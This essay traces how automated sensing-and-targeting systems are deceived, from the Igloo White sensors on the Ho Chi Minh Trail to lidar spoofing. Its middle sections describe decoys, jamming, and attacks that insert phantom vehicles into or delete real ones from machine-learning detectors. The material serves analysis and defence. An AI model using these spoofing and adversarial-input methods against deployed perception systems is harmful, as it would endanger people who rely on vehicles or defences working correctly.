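# Deceiving automated sense-and-decide systems: from the Ho Chi Minh Trail sensors to AI targeting

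## How a sense-and-decide system works and where it can be deceived

A sense-and-decide system is a chain of sensors, processing and decision rules that selects targets or actions, with or without a person approving each one. Examples include an air-defence radar that cues a missile battery, a line of ground sensors that directs aircraft to a road, and the laser scanner and software that make a driverless car brake. Such a system can fail because an opponent plants false signals or hides true ones, or because its owners judge it by numbers that do not track its real effect. Either failure can occur alone, but each makes the other worse.

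### The stages of the chain

Suppose the task is to find trucks on a road at night and attack them. A moving truck shakes the ground, gives off heat and reflects radar waves, and a sensor turns one of these effects into an electrical signal. Wind, rain, cattle and the sensor's own circuits also add to the signal, so the processor reports a detection only when the signal rises above a set threshold. With a high threshold, the system misses trucks that produce weak signals, but lowering it causes more false detections from sources such as wind and rain.

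The *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, 2012) gives an equation for the power of a returning radar echo that reduces to P = kσ/R⁴. Here R is the distance to the object, σ is its radar cross section (how strongly it reflects back towards the radar, in square metres), and k combines the properties of the radar itself. Distance is raised to the fourth power because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. If the processor registers only echoes of at least P₀, the greatest range at which it detects the object is the fourth root of kσ/P₀, so raising the threshold sixteenfold halves the range.

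Next, a rule or a trained model classifies the detections as trucks, tractors, animals and so on. Trained models have their own weakness, adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies them. Then, before any action, a fixed rule or a person decides whether to attack, what to attack first and which weapon to use, or a person approves a list that the machine has drawn up.

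After an attack, military staffs estimate what it destroyed, a step called damage assessment. They usually do this in levels, asking first what physical damage the target suffered, then whether it can still do its job, and finally what has happened to the larger system it belonged to, in this case the flow of supplies. The first report is quick and often rests on a single source, such as video from the attacking aircraft. If nobody has seen the result, analysts may enter the damage they expected and correct it as evidence comes in. The assessment then informs the decision whether to attack again, change the weapon or send the aircraft elsewhere. Over months, it also influences budgets and where the threshold is set.

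### Concealment, decoys, spoofing and jamming

Concealment keeps a real object from being detected. It works on the first two stages by weakening the signal until it stays below the threshold. This is difficult against radar. According to the handbook, an aircraft that loses a quarter of its radar cross section is still visible at 93 percent of the original range. To halve the range, its designers must reduce the cross section by fifteen sixteenths.

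A decoy is a false object built so that a system will mistake it for a real one. The sensor and the threshold both work properly, because the object does return an echo or give off heat, but the system classifies it wrongly. A decoy truck only has to match a real truck in whatever the sensor measures, even if it looks nothing like one to the eye. The standard radar example is the corner reflector, a set of metal plates that meet at right angles. A flat plate returns almost no echo unless it faces the radar squarely, but a corner reflector returns an echo nearly as strong as the plate's strongest over some 60 degrees to either side.

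Spoofing requires no physical object; it feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes these attacks as acting on the physical signal, before the sensor converts it into digital data. Securing the computers and the links between them therefore does not help, because the data are already false when they arrive. The paper treats injecting the false signal and masking the true one as separate aims of the attacker. A spoofer may need to do both, since a sensor that still receives the true signal clearly may be able to tell it from the false one.

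Jamming hides the true echo in noise, so that it no longer stands out at the threshold. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division classes jamming as concealment and deceptive transmission as forgery. Forgery can waste less power, because a forged signal ideally matches the radar's receiver as well as a real echo does, while noise often does not. For example, a 500-watt jammer that spreads its output over 200 megahertz puts only 7.5 watts into a receiver with a bandwidth of 3 megahertz. Jamming from the target itself also fails at close range. The noise travels one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power, so as the target approaches, the echo strengthens faster than the noise until the radar can detect the target again. Some missiles can also home in on the jammer's signal.

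Deception can also work at the later stages. Enough plausible targets, whatever the quality of each one, can use up the weapons or attention available at the decision stage. At the damage assessment stage, an opponent can make an intact vehicle look wrecked, which stops further attacks on it, or make light damage look heavy.

### Faking a presence and faking an absence

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how states might reassure one another about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish between faking the absence of a signal and faking its presence. They discuss a hypothetical weapon that could fire only after its sensors registered an enemy attack. An enemy who wanted to keep it locked would have to fake the absence of a signal. A second mechanism would disable a state's own assets if sensors registered that the state had struck first, so an enemy who wanted to trigger it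 wrongly would have to fake a signal. Patell and Guest note that faking an absence often amounts to jamming, but that with radar or seismic sensors, producing false positives may be easier than suppressing the true signal perfectly.

There are good reasons to think that faking a target is easier than hiding one. A false truck has to be convincing only until the system commits to a decision, whereas a hidden truck must stay below the threshold of every sensor it passes for the whole journey, and the means of hiding it must not attract notice. The physics of radar also supports this. Setting the handbook's equations for a one-way signal and a two-way echo equal shows that imitating an object of 10 square metres at 10 kilometres takes about eight billionths of the power that the radar directs at it. The false echo must also match the real one in timing and frequency, but producing it is still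 much easier than removing fifteen sixteenths of a reflection.

The decision rule can also change whether it is harder to hide a truck or to fake one. Suppose five sensors along the road each have a 20 percent chance of detecting a well-hidden truck. If one detection is enough to raise the alarm, the system catches the truck 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five must agree, it catches the truck about three times in ten thousand. A fake that fools each sensor 20 percent of the time would be accepted at the same rates. Relying on any single sensor therefore makes trucks harder to hide but easier to fake.

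That calculation assumes that the sensors err independently. Five sensors of one type that can all be fooled by the same trick are closer to one sensor than to five independent ones, so the usual advice is to mix types. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) recommends combining different sensors and illuminating a target from several angles to counter concealment. To counter spoofing, it recommends checking whether a signal's timing, frequency and angle agree with one another, and whether the apparent object moves plausibly.

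Experiments with lidar, the sensor that maps a driverless car's surroundings by timing laser pulses, confirm the difference. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes earlier laser spoofing as "naturally additive" because shining a laser at the sensor adds points to its picture, making it show objects that are not there. The paper's attack makes a real object vanish by sending back false echoes that fall below the sensor's minimum operational threshold, so the processing discards them.

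In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) compared the two attacks by simulating them on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, producing more than 460,000 lidar scans. For insertion, they added a phantom vehicle made of 100 to 1,000 points. For deletion, they removed 90 to 100 percent of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. Because a real deletion device does not always catch the lidar's pulse, they made the deletion fail at random in some scans, at rates measured on real equipment. They then ran nine detection models on the results. An insertion counted as a success if the model drew a box that closely matched the phantom, and a deletion counted as a success if no box matched the real vehicle.

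Models that scored better on ordinary driving data tended to resist deletion better but to detect phantoms as real vehicles more often. Across the nine models, the rankings for the two kinds of robustness were inversely related, with an R² of 0.87. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness against phantoms to a common training method in which engineers add examples by pasting recorded objects into other scenes. Their phantoms are also recorded vehicles replayed into other scenes, so some of the effect may be specific to that kind of phantom, and nine models is a small sample. The inverse relationship is still plausible, because a detector that can recognise a vehicle from the few points left after deletion can also mistake a few planted points for a vehicle.

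### Hit rate, false alarms and precision

A detector's hit rate is the share of real targets that it flags. A false alarm is a detection where no real target exists. Precision is the share of detections that are real targets. The owner can use the hit rate to estimate how many trucks are getting through, and precision to judge how far to trust an alarm.

Suppose 100 real trucks use a road, and a detector flags 80 of them but also raises 20 false alarms from wind and animals. Its hit rate is 80 percent (80 of 100 trucks), and so is its precision (80 of 100 detections). The enemy then sets out 200 decoys, and the detector flags 60 percent of them, or 120. It still flags the same 80 trucks and raises the same 20 other false alarms, but it now makes 220 detections, so its precision falls to 80/220, about 36 percent. The detector and its hit rate have not changed, and a test on the original mix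 of trucks, wind and animals would still show 80 percent precision.

Precision therefore depends on both the detector and its surroundings, and it can fall sharply without any deception. If the enemy sends only 10 trucks down the road and puts out no decoys, the detector flags 8 of them and still raises the same 20 false alarms, so precision is 29 percent.

The natural response to the decoys is to raise the threshold. The more closely the decoys resemble trucks, the more real trucks the system will miss for each decoy it rejects. Suppose, for illustration, that the higher threshold reduces the share of decoys flagged from 60 percent to 30, the number of other false alarms from 20 to 5, and the number of trucks flagged from 80 to 50.

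| | No decoys | 200 decoys | 200 decoys, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks flagged | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Other false alarms | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| All detections | 100 | 220 | 115 |
| Precision | 80% | 36% | 43% |
| Trucks missed | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The owner has gained seven percentage points of precision but misses 30 more trucks. Better decoys make this trade-off worse. If the sensor cannot tell decoys from trucks at all, changing the threshold removes both in equal proportion, so precision cannot exceed the share of trucks among the objects on the road, which is 100 in 300. Only a different kind of information would help, such as a reading from a second sensor that measures something the decoys lack.

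Whether 36 percent precision is tolerable depends on how the loss from a wasted attack compares with the gain from a good one. At 80 percent precision there are four good attacks for each wasted one, so attacking every detection is worthwhile as long as the loss is less than four times the gain. At 36 percent, the loss must be less than about 0.57 times the gain.

### False inputs and misleading scores

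The second kind of failure comes from the system's owner rather than from inputs the enemy has corrupted. Every organisation that runs such a system needs a success metric, a number by which it judges the system or the unit that operates it. This may be trucks destroyed, or something easier to count, such as attacks flown. The metric can mislead without any enemy deception if it measures effort instead of effect, or if people begin to work to raise the number. The latter is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

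The two failures occur together when the owner records an attack on a decoy as a success. Suppose the owner can make 100 attacks a night, each attack destroys whatever is at the aim point, and analysts count a truck destroyed wherever they see a burning wreck. Without decoys, the 100 attacks go to the 100 detections, destroying 80 trucks and hitting empty ground 20 times. The analysts record the 20 as misses, so their count of 80 trucks destroyed is correct.

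With the 200 decoys in place, there are 220 detections but still only 100 attacks. If the crews cannot tell the detections apart, then on average 36 attacks hit trucks, 55 hit decoys and 9 hit empty ground. The analysts see 91 wrecks, so the score rises from 80 to 91 even though the number of trucks destroyed falls from 80 to 36.

The inflated score resulted from both the enemy's decoys and the owner's rule of counting wrecks, which was accurate until the decoys came. If the analysts had been able to examine the wrecks, the decoys would still have wasted more than half of the attacks, but the score would have been 36 and the owner would have known that something was wrong. Instead, a commander who sees a score of 91 has reason to send more aircraft to the same road, and engineers who retrain the classifier on the recorded successes will teach it that decoys are trucks. The enemy, seeing the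 decoys draw fire, has good reason to build more.

Inspecting the damage more closely might not expose the error, because something did burn. Checking again with the same sensor might not either, because whatever made the decoy pass for a truck before the attack may still do so afterwards. The third level of assessment has a better chance, because 91 destroyed trucks a night is hard to reconcile with supplies that keep arriving at the far end. That comparison needs ground truth, which is knowledge of what was there or what happened, established independently of the system being judged. Such knowledge is scarce during a campaign when the enemy holds the road.

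## The sensor network in Laos and the countermeasures against it, 1966 to 1972

From 1967 to 1972 the United States tried to watch and bomb the roads North Vietnam held through southern Laos, using a chain of sensors, computers and aircraft. The roads were part of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to South Vietnam. Porters and bicycles carried the first loads in 1959, and heavy truck traffic began in 1965. Within seven years the network had some four thousand miles of roads, rivers and trails, according to a North Vietnamese general cited in *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official history of the American air campaign. Jungle hid much of the network. Rain flooded the roads from May to September, so most trucks moved between November and April.

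Interdiction means attacking an enemy's supplies and troops on their way to the battlefield. In Laos it depended on finding trucks that moved at night, under trees, in areas where the Americans had few people on the ground.

### The barrier plan

By the spring of 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. That January, Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School had suggested instead a line of barbed wire and mines to obstruct the enemy and expose him to air attack. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, objected that it would need too many troops and take too long to build. McNamara gave the Army money to begin research anyway, and he asked a group of academic scientists to assess the idea. They worked through the Jason Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank, which arranged short projects for outside scholars.

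*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set out the resulting design. Deitchman recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five of the scientists worked out the basic scheme in one afternoon. The design had one zone against troops on foot and another, about 100 by 40 kilometres, against trucks. In the truck zone, there would be an acoustic sensor roughly every mile along the main roads. Patrol aircraft would monitor the sensors day and night and call in strike aircraft with cluster bombs, which scatter hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Running both zones was expected to cost about $800 million a year.

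The designers assumed that pilots would not see the trucks. They expected the sensors to locate a convoy of ten trucks to within about a kilometre, and a single aircraft to cover that stretch with 24 cluster bombs. Without accounting for countermeasures, they estimated that the barrier would detect nearly every convoy and destroy about 30 percent of the moving targets. They presumed that the North Vietnamese would stop driving if they suffered such losses.

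Deitchman and colleagues nevertheless expected countermeasures within a few months, and they advised installing the barrier only as a first version, to be improved constantly. They wrote that the enemy might send trucks singly, drive one truck up and down to confuse the system, open new roads, or switch to bicycles and porters. The enemy might also run stationary engines beside the sensors to drown out real traffic, but would first have to find the sensors and then keep hundreds of engines going all day. They worried most about a trap in which the enemy set off sensors on purpose to draw aircraft towards hidden guns, which they called probably the most effective countermeasure available. They admitted that defeating it needed much more thought. For later versions, they proposed adding seismic sensors, which detect ground vibration, and using a computer to distinguish the pattern of a real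 convoy from a false one.

They also wanted surprise, because an enemy who met the new weapons gradually would understand them before the full system was in place. In mid-September 1966 McNamara appointed an Army general to build the barrier, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the study. A year later, before the sensors in Laos began operating, he announced at a press conference that an electronic barrier was going up south of the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams. By mid-1968 a Bangkok newspaper had reported that the United States was dropping secret sensors along the trail and that they signalled to American aircraft, according to the Air Force report *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968).

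North Vietnamese artillery stopped work on the ground barrier early in 1968, and the US government cancelled it the next year. The sensor network in Laos continued under the code name Igloo White.

### From sensor to strike

Igloo White began reporting trucks on 1 December 1967, and within a month it had located convoys precisely enough for aircraft to attack them. A separate trial against troops on foot began on 20 January 1968, but commanders almost immediately diverted the sensors to the defence of Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base. The trial therefore never established how well the network could find people walking. From November 1968 to the spring of 1972, the Air Force used Igloo White in seven successive interdiction campaigns, all named Commando Hunt.

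Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Some acoustic sensors hung from the trees by parachute, while others stuck in the ground with only an antenna, shaped like a weed stalk, showing. The most common type was a 25-pound seismic spike that cost $619 in 1972. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the total at about 20,000 sensors. Their batteries ran down after some weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements.

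When a truck passed, the sensor sent a coded radio signal identifying itself. The signal was too weak to reach the ground station, so converted airliners, each with a crew of 17 or 18, took turns circling within range around the clock. They relayed the signal to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where Task Force Alpha had about 400 people. From late 1968, two IBM 360/65 computers there stored the reports and matched each one to the recorded position of its sensor.

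Analysts then had to decide whether the signal came from a truck. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, set off the seismic sensors. The sensors that entered service from October 1968 could be controlled by radio, and one model combined seismic and acoustic detection, so an analyst who saw vibration could switch on a microphone and listen for engines. As with the mixed sensors discussed earlier, the second reading helped because it measured a different physical effect. The audio could still mislead. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre, remembered voices on the tapes, which radio interference had put there without any enemy action. They might have come from an airfield in Thailand or from the Saigon police.

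Two strings at known positions were enough to estimate speed. If one string detected trucks at 21:00 and another, four kilometres further on, detected them at 21:24, the convoy was travelling at 10 kilometres an hour and should be another five kilometres along the road at 21:54. An error of 10 percent in the speed would put that prediction off by half a kilometre, and the drivers might stop or turn off in the meantime. In early 1969 Task Force Alpha laid out special zones along the truck routes, each with three strings, to measure the size, direction and speed of convoys.

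In the spring of 1969 the centre began passing the predicted place and time to an airborne command post, which converted the place into coordinates for loran, a navigation system that fixes an aircraft's position from the timing of radio signals sent by ground stations. Two or more F-4 fighter-bombers flew to the point in single file and saturated it with bomblets. A later technique, Commando Bolt, was simpler. When a certain string of sensors detected traffic, aircraft bombed coordinates based on the string's position. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in February 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck accurately, so the aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone. The aircraft could therefore attack through cloud, foliage and darkness.

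This method also removed a check. According to Gatlin, the original procedure was for the command post to have a spotter aircraft verify the target. If a crew bombed a zone without seeing a truck, there was no further check for a false signal that the analysts had missed, and the crew often could not tell afterwards whether any trucks had been there. Major General Alton Slay, operations chief of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove that Commando Bolt "killed a single truck".

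The AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft with side-firing guns, found most of its targets with its own heat sensor, low-light television and detector for truck ignition systems. A false report from the ground might send a gunship to an empty road, but the crew would still look before firing.

### Finding and fooling the sensors

The North Vietnamese were certainly an adaptive adversary, one that studies a defence and changes its methods in response. The evidence for particular tricks against the sensors varies widely.

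There is good evidence for the simplest countermeasure, which was to find the sensors and destroy them. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, head of North Vietnam's logistics department, said his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft came down less steeply and whatever it released appeared to take longer to land than a bomb. Soldiers who knew roughly where a sensor had landed could search for it or avoid it. American recordings support his account. On a tape the Air Force played to a Senate committee, a work crew chops down a tree to reach a sensor, and the tree falls on them. On another, a sergeant orders a soldier up a tree to fetch the sensor's parachute because he wants the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. The tapes show that soldiers went after the sensors, but not how many they found.

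The evidence for the use of recorded truck noise is much weaker. Nalty writes that the enemy could deceive sensors, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises", but he gives no date, place or unit, and he supports the passage with three books by journalists. A recording would have had a limited effect, because the most common sensor detected ground vibration, and a loudspeaker shakes the ground far less than a loaded truck.

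A trial from March to June 1971 provides some indirect evidence. Task Force Alpha had 44 engine detectors dropped where other sensors were already working. The detectors responded to electromagnetic signals from petrol engines' ignition systems, which a recording of engine noise would not reproduce, and they agreed with the acoustic or seismic sensors about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements could also arise without deception, because the detectors missed diesel trucks and mistook lightning for engines. The trial covered 44 places in one season, so it cannot rule out occasional use of recordings, but the results make it unlikely that recordings accounted for much of the traffic reported there.

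A real truck driven back and forth would have passed the same test. Deitchman and colleagues had foreseen that trick in 1966, but Nalty does not include it in his summary of enemy countermeasures. Without a documented case, it remains only a possibility. The same is true of the trap that had worried the designers most, in which the enemy would set off sensors on purpose to lure aircraft. North Vietnamese gunners did prepare traps for aircraft, but the bait Nalty describes is a dummy gun position with real guns hidden nearby.

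The Air & Space Forces Association states that the North Vietnamese tried to fool the sensors by herding animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine from trees, but it offers no recording or named witness for either claim. Animals already caused false alarms, so herding them past a seismic sensor could plausibly have worked, but an analyst could not have told a deliberate herd from a stray one. Urine could have affected only the "people sniffer", a chemical sensor for sweat and urine, and not the acoustic and seismic sensors that made up most of the network.

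### Hidden roads, cleared mines and gaps in the patrols

Other countermeasures targeted the rest of the chain rather than the sensors. The evidence for them is generally better, partly because American commanders and analysts reported many of them.

New roads were the most effective countermeasure. Sensors could report traffic only on routes the Americans had already found, and by the first Commando Hunt campaign an estimated 19,450 engineers and labourers were repairing and extending the road network. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, they built one or two miles of new road a day even at the height of the bombing. Workers hid open stretches under trellises hung with vines and cut branches. By January 1973, according to Nalty, a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover except when fording streams or crossing them on bridges built just below the surface.

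Photo interpreters also found errors of several thousand metres on the standard American charts. In August 1969 a team of local scouts working for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found 52 trucks parked under camouflage for the coming dry season. When the scouts returned to headquarters, they could not find the place on the charts used for air strikes, so the agency reinforced the team and sent it back by helicopter with explosives.

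The North Vietnamese also built decoys. Nalty describes dummy truck parks with wood or canvas vehicles, visible from the air but not obvious enough to arouse immediate suspicion. Soldiers sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that gunfire started a blaze that blinded heat sensors and made the wreck look like a newly destroyed truck. Nalty reports both practices as fact but doesn't estimate how common they were. They deceived aircrews and photo interpreters, and the burning wrecks could mislead damage assessment, but neither would have activated a sensor designed to detect the sound of a moving truck.

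Mines were supposed to keep a bombed road closed. Slay, an American general, gave his only unqualified endorsement to a mine with long trip-wires that spread out when it landed. Thieu, his North Vietnamese counterpart, said that grenades, thrown rocks or branches dragged on ropes easily cleared an area full of them. Thieu had reason to make the job sound easy, but Slay himself conceded that the enemy could use metal to set off another type, a magnetic mine, harmlessly. The evidence for mine clearing is therefore reasonably strong, though for the trip-wire mine it rests on Thieu's word.

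The air force's daily schedule also left a gap in its patrols. Day patrols flew home in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, and the black-painted gunships could not safely arrive before dark because anti-aircraft gunners would see them against the pale sky. In the last campaign, during the dry season of 1971–72, North Vietnamese convoys used this gap to drive with what Nalty calls comparative impunity. The account is credible even without a count of the trucks, because the American schedule explains why the tactic worked.

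Anti-aircraft guns were also a countermeasure, because they made it harder for the Americans to detect targets. After President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, the North Vietnamese moved guns south into Laos, and American estimates of their number rose from 166 to 621 in five months. Over the most heavily defended areas, crews had to search from heights that made their airborne sensors less effective. Jets flying fast over defended jungle could not drop every ground sensor where planners wanted it, and a string of sensors that missed the road produced no useful data.

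### American replies

Task Force Alpha learned to infer hidden roads from truck movements. It monitored sensors beyond the points that aircraft had bombed and mined. If trucks activated those sensors while the road was still closed, there had to be a bypass, and reconnaissance aircraft photographed the area to find it. Technicians also divided the region into small sectors and compared traffic in neighbouring ones. If a convoy disappeared between two sectors, it had probably turned off into a storage area or onto an unmapped road. Once analysts suspected a depot, they could have microphones dropped there to pick up engines and voices.

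These methods worked best on roads that branched off from the monitored network. A route that avoided the sensors entirely would produce no discrepancy for the analysts to notice.

Scouts on the ground could sometimes fill that gap. After the rainy season of 1969, Task Force Alpha concluded that the weather had effectively closed the trail from June to September. Scouts' reports broadly agreed, but during the worst of the July rain they had found moderate traffic on one road southeast of the supply hub at Tchepone, where the North Vietnamese had laid logs over the soft ground. The scouts provided an independent check that the sensors could not, yet Air Force headquarters made little use of their reports. The reports arrived late, and bombing had to stop wherever a team was working. After the first Commando Hunt campaign, 159 aircrew and staff answered a survey about their sources. Asked what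 had most influenced their planning, 56 percent named visual reconnaissance, 27 percent named the sensors and nobody named the scouts.

The scientists of 1966 had made continual change a condition of building the barrier. The sensors did improve from year to year, but the bombing adapted less. Colonel William Skliar, who headed the Seventh Air Force's control centre during the 1970–71 campaign, complained that aircraft attacked essentially the same bottlenecks every dry season, at about the same time, until each looked like "a small section of the surface of the moon". Trucks kept getting past. Skliar blamed "inertia" and "static tactics", which he said let the enemy put repair crews where they were needed most and guns where they would shoot down the most aircraft.

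### Why so much got through

The number of trucks destroyed was disputed from the start, but nobody doubted that enough supplies arrived for North Vietnam to keep fighting. Possible explanations are active deception, concealment, the incomplete map and North Vietnam's capacity to absorb losses.

Deception of the ground sensors is the least convincing main cause, because it has the weakest evidence and the result can be explained without it. Nalty leaves it out of his overall verdict, where he cites the jungle's concealment, North Vietnamese resilience and control of the tempo of the war, the limits of the technology, and ignorance of the trail. In the 1969 survey, 35 percent of respondents called the sensor-based intelligence entirely accurate, and only 4 percent said it was wrong as much as half the time. However, a successful deception might leave no trace in American records, and crews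 who bombed by coordinates in the dark were poorly placed to notice one.

The map was incomplete largely because the roads were so well hidden, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of concealment. Together they explain why sensors and aircraft missed so much traffic, but not fully why the losses the bombing did inflict had so little effect on the war.

The small amount of supplies that North Vietnamese forces in the South needed matters most here. The Seventh Air Force estimated it at 43 tons a day for normal activity. The 1966 design assumed that 180 tons a day moved down the road. Destroying 30 percent of that would have left 126 tons, nearly three times the requirement. To push deliveries below 43 tons, the barrier and the trail workers' own consumption would together have had to remove more than three quarters of the cargo.

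Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and that more than two thirds of this cargo reached the battlefield. If Thayer was right, less than a third was lost on the way, which is close to the rate of destruction the designers had hoped for in 1966. His figures suggest that the design failed less because of its engineering than because the designers misjudged what losses the North Vietnamese would accept, since they kept sending trucks.

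The losses also hurt North Vietnam less than they appeared to from the air. The Soviet Union, China and other allies supplied the trucks, and drivers abandoned them under attack so that they would survive to drive again. North Vietnam usually chose when to fight, so its commanders could wait until enough supplies had accumulated.

Some officers thought the campaign had achieved more. General David Jones of the Seventh Air Force credited it with helping to prevent a 1969 offensive on the scale of the 1968 Tet attacks on cities across South Vietnam. Communist troops did go hungry in parts of the South in 1969. But Tet itself had used up men and supplies, and the CIA attributed the shortages mainly to events inside South Vietnam. Even Thayer accepted that the bombing probably limited enemy activity, though the limit was high.

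### The warning dispute of 1972

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of its forces crossed the demilitarised zone, where McNamara's ground barrier would have stood, and others attacked from bases along the trail. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, tanks had come all the way down the trail without the sensors detecting them.

General Lucius Clay, the commander of the Pacific Air Forces, asked his analysts how they had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant replied on 20 May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the road network, not a malfunction. Much of the equipment might have travelled part of the way on roads the Americans did not know about. River traffic was also hard to monitor, and nobody had mapped the bicycle paths and footpaths.

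Part of the disagreement was over what counts as warning. The sensors registered traffic on the roads they covered, and their defenders could fairly call that detection. But a count of trucks on known roads did not show how much was moving elsewhere, or whether the cargo was routine supply or preparation for an invasion. The count could even be misleading. After January 1972 the sensors registered a large drop in truck traffic through southern Laos, but they would have done so whether traffic had fallen or had shifted to roads without sensors.

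North Vietnam's imports also showed signs of preparation. Their total almost tripled in 1971, and the country ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone that year as it had acquired from all its suppliers in 1970. Four fifths of the Soviet vehicles arrived at least six weeks before the attack. Nalty thinks the orders were more probably meant to cover losses expected in the coming offensive than to replace trucks destroyed on the trail.

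Some analysts argued that the invasion did not show that the bombing had failed. Charles Liddell, at Pacific Air Forces headquarters, held that the campaign had hurt North Vietnam but that its leaders had been willing to bear the sacrifice. Colonel Herman Gilster later suggested that they might have attacked because the bombing had worked so well that their stocks in the South would soon have run too low. Gilster may be right, but his explanation makes the campaign's success very hard to test, since the absence of an invasion would also have been taken as evidence that the bombing had worked.

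Sturdevant believed that sensors could have detected a build-up of this kind only if reconnaissance had first found most of the roads and trails, aircraft had planted "many, many, more sensors", and the surveillance centre had had the staff and machines to handle the extra reports. Sturdevant concluded that doing this in southern Laos would have taken too many lives and too much money.

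## The count of destroyed trucks, 1968 to 1973

The Seventh Air Force judged its campaigns in Laos largely by the number of trucks its aircrews claimed to have destroyed or damaged. The Air & Space Forces Association gives the claims as 6,000 for the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 for 1969–70 and 20,000 for 1970–71. Claims for the four dry seasons from 1968 to 1972 totaled about 46,000. The exact figure for 1970–71 was 20,926, with 16,226 trucks destroyed and 4,700 damaged. That figure caused the most serious dispute because it exceeded American estimates of how many trucks North Vietnam owned.

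### From a hit to a claim

The crew that made an attack also reported its result, and the Seventh Air Force added up the reports. A regulation of February 1970 defined "destroyed" and "damaged". *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), an official history written during the war, reproduces the definitions. A truck counted as destroyed if it had vanished after a direct bomb hit, was burning with visible flames, or had become a mass of twisted metal. In general, it had to be beyond use or repair. A truck counted as damaged if it had lost parts such as wheels or fenders, had stopped and could not go on, or had overturned without burning.

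The crew of an AC-130 gunship, circling at night at around 9,000 feet, could seldom see such details through a heat sensor or a low-light television camera. AC-130 crews made 61 percent of the truck claims in 1970–71, and they used a simpler rule based on where their shells landed. They counted a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, whether or not the truck burned, and as damaged if the shell landed one mil low. A mil is about a thousandth of the distance to the target, so a shell fired from 12,000 feet away could miss by about 12 feet and the truck would still count as damaged. A direct hit from the smaller 20-millimetre gun counted only as damage unless a fire or explosion followed.

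The crews adopted this rule late in 1970 without orders from any higher headquarters, while the Air Force was enlarging the gunship fleet and fitting every AC-130 with 40-millimetre guns. They had some reason to trust the guns, especially with a new shell lined with misch metal, an alloy that ignites on impact. In a combat trial in January and February 1971, crews needed an average of 51 standard shells to destroy a truck but only 16 of the new ones.

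The crews in that trial scored both kinds of shell by what they could see from the air, and the new shell's effects were easier to notice because it caused four to five times as many fires and explosions. When an Air Force laboratory compared the two in September 1971, the new shell was three times as effective at starting fires, but the standard shell was twice as effective at causing fragment damage and fuel leaks. The new shell may well have been better against trucks, but the ratio of 51 to 16 probably overstates the difference.

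Cole also gives monthly results for the AC-130s, from which one can work out how much the count depended on hits without fire.

| 1971 | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 301 | 290 | 338 |
| Trucks claimed as destroyed | 1,394 | 2,126 | 3,339 |
| Fires and explosions after hits | 1,998 | 2,902 | 2,295 |
| Trucks destroyed per mission | 4.6 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Fires and explosions per truck destroyed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

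At least 1,044 of the trucks that crews counted as destroyed in March neither burned nor exploded, even if every fire and explosion came from a different truck. The true number must be higher, since one truck could produce several explosions. Across all aircraft, truck claims doubled between the dry seasons of 1969–70 and 1970–71, but the fires and explosions that crews reported with them fell from about 22,000 to about 16,000. More of the trucks may have been empty or carrying rice, which would have made them less likely to burn. A rule that counted trucks as destroyed if they were hit but didn't burn would have the same effect, and the gunship crews are known to have used one.

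### The new rule and the test at Bien Hoa

On 28 April 1971 the commander of the Seventh Air Force met his staff and some of the AC-130 crews near Saigon to discuss the claims. They concluded that the crews were reporting honestly but that the criteria were doubtful. From 1 May, a truck had to explode or burn steadily before a gunship crew could count it as destroyed. Any other direct hit counted as damage, and a near miss no longer counted at all.

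On 12 May the Air Force tested the guns on a firing range at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. The targets were eight salvaged American army trucks, some with their engines running and two loaded with fuel. An AC-130 attacked them with the tactics it used in Laos and hit all but one. The two trucks carrying fuel burned. Other direct hits left anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage, and near misses did little except puncture tyres.

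The results supported the change because a direct hit did not always destroy a truck, but eight trucks are too few to establish how often it did. The ground was also muddy, which would have smothered the blast and fragments from near misses. Cole suggests that near misses on the drier roads of Laos may have done more damage, so the new rule could have undercounted damage there.

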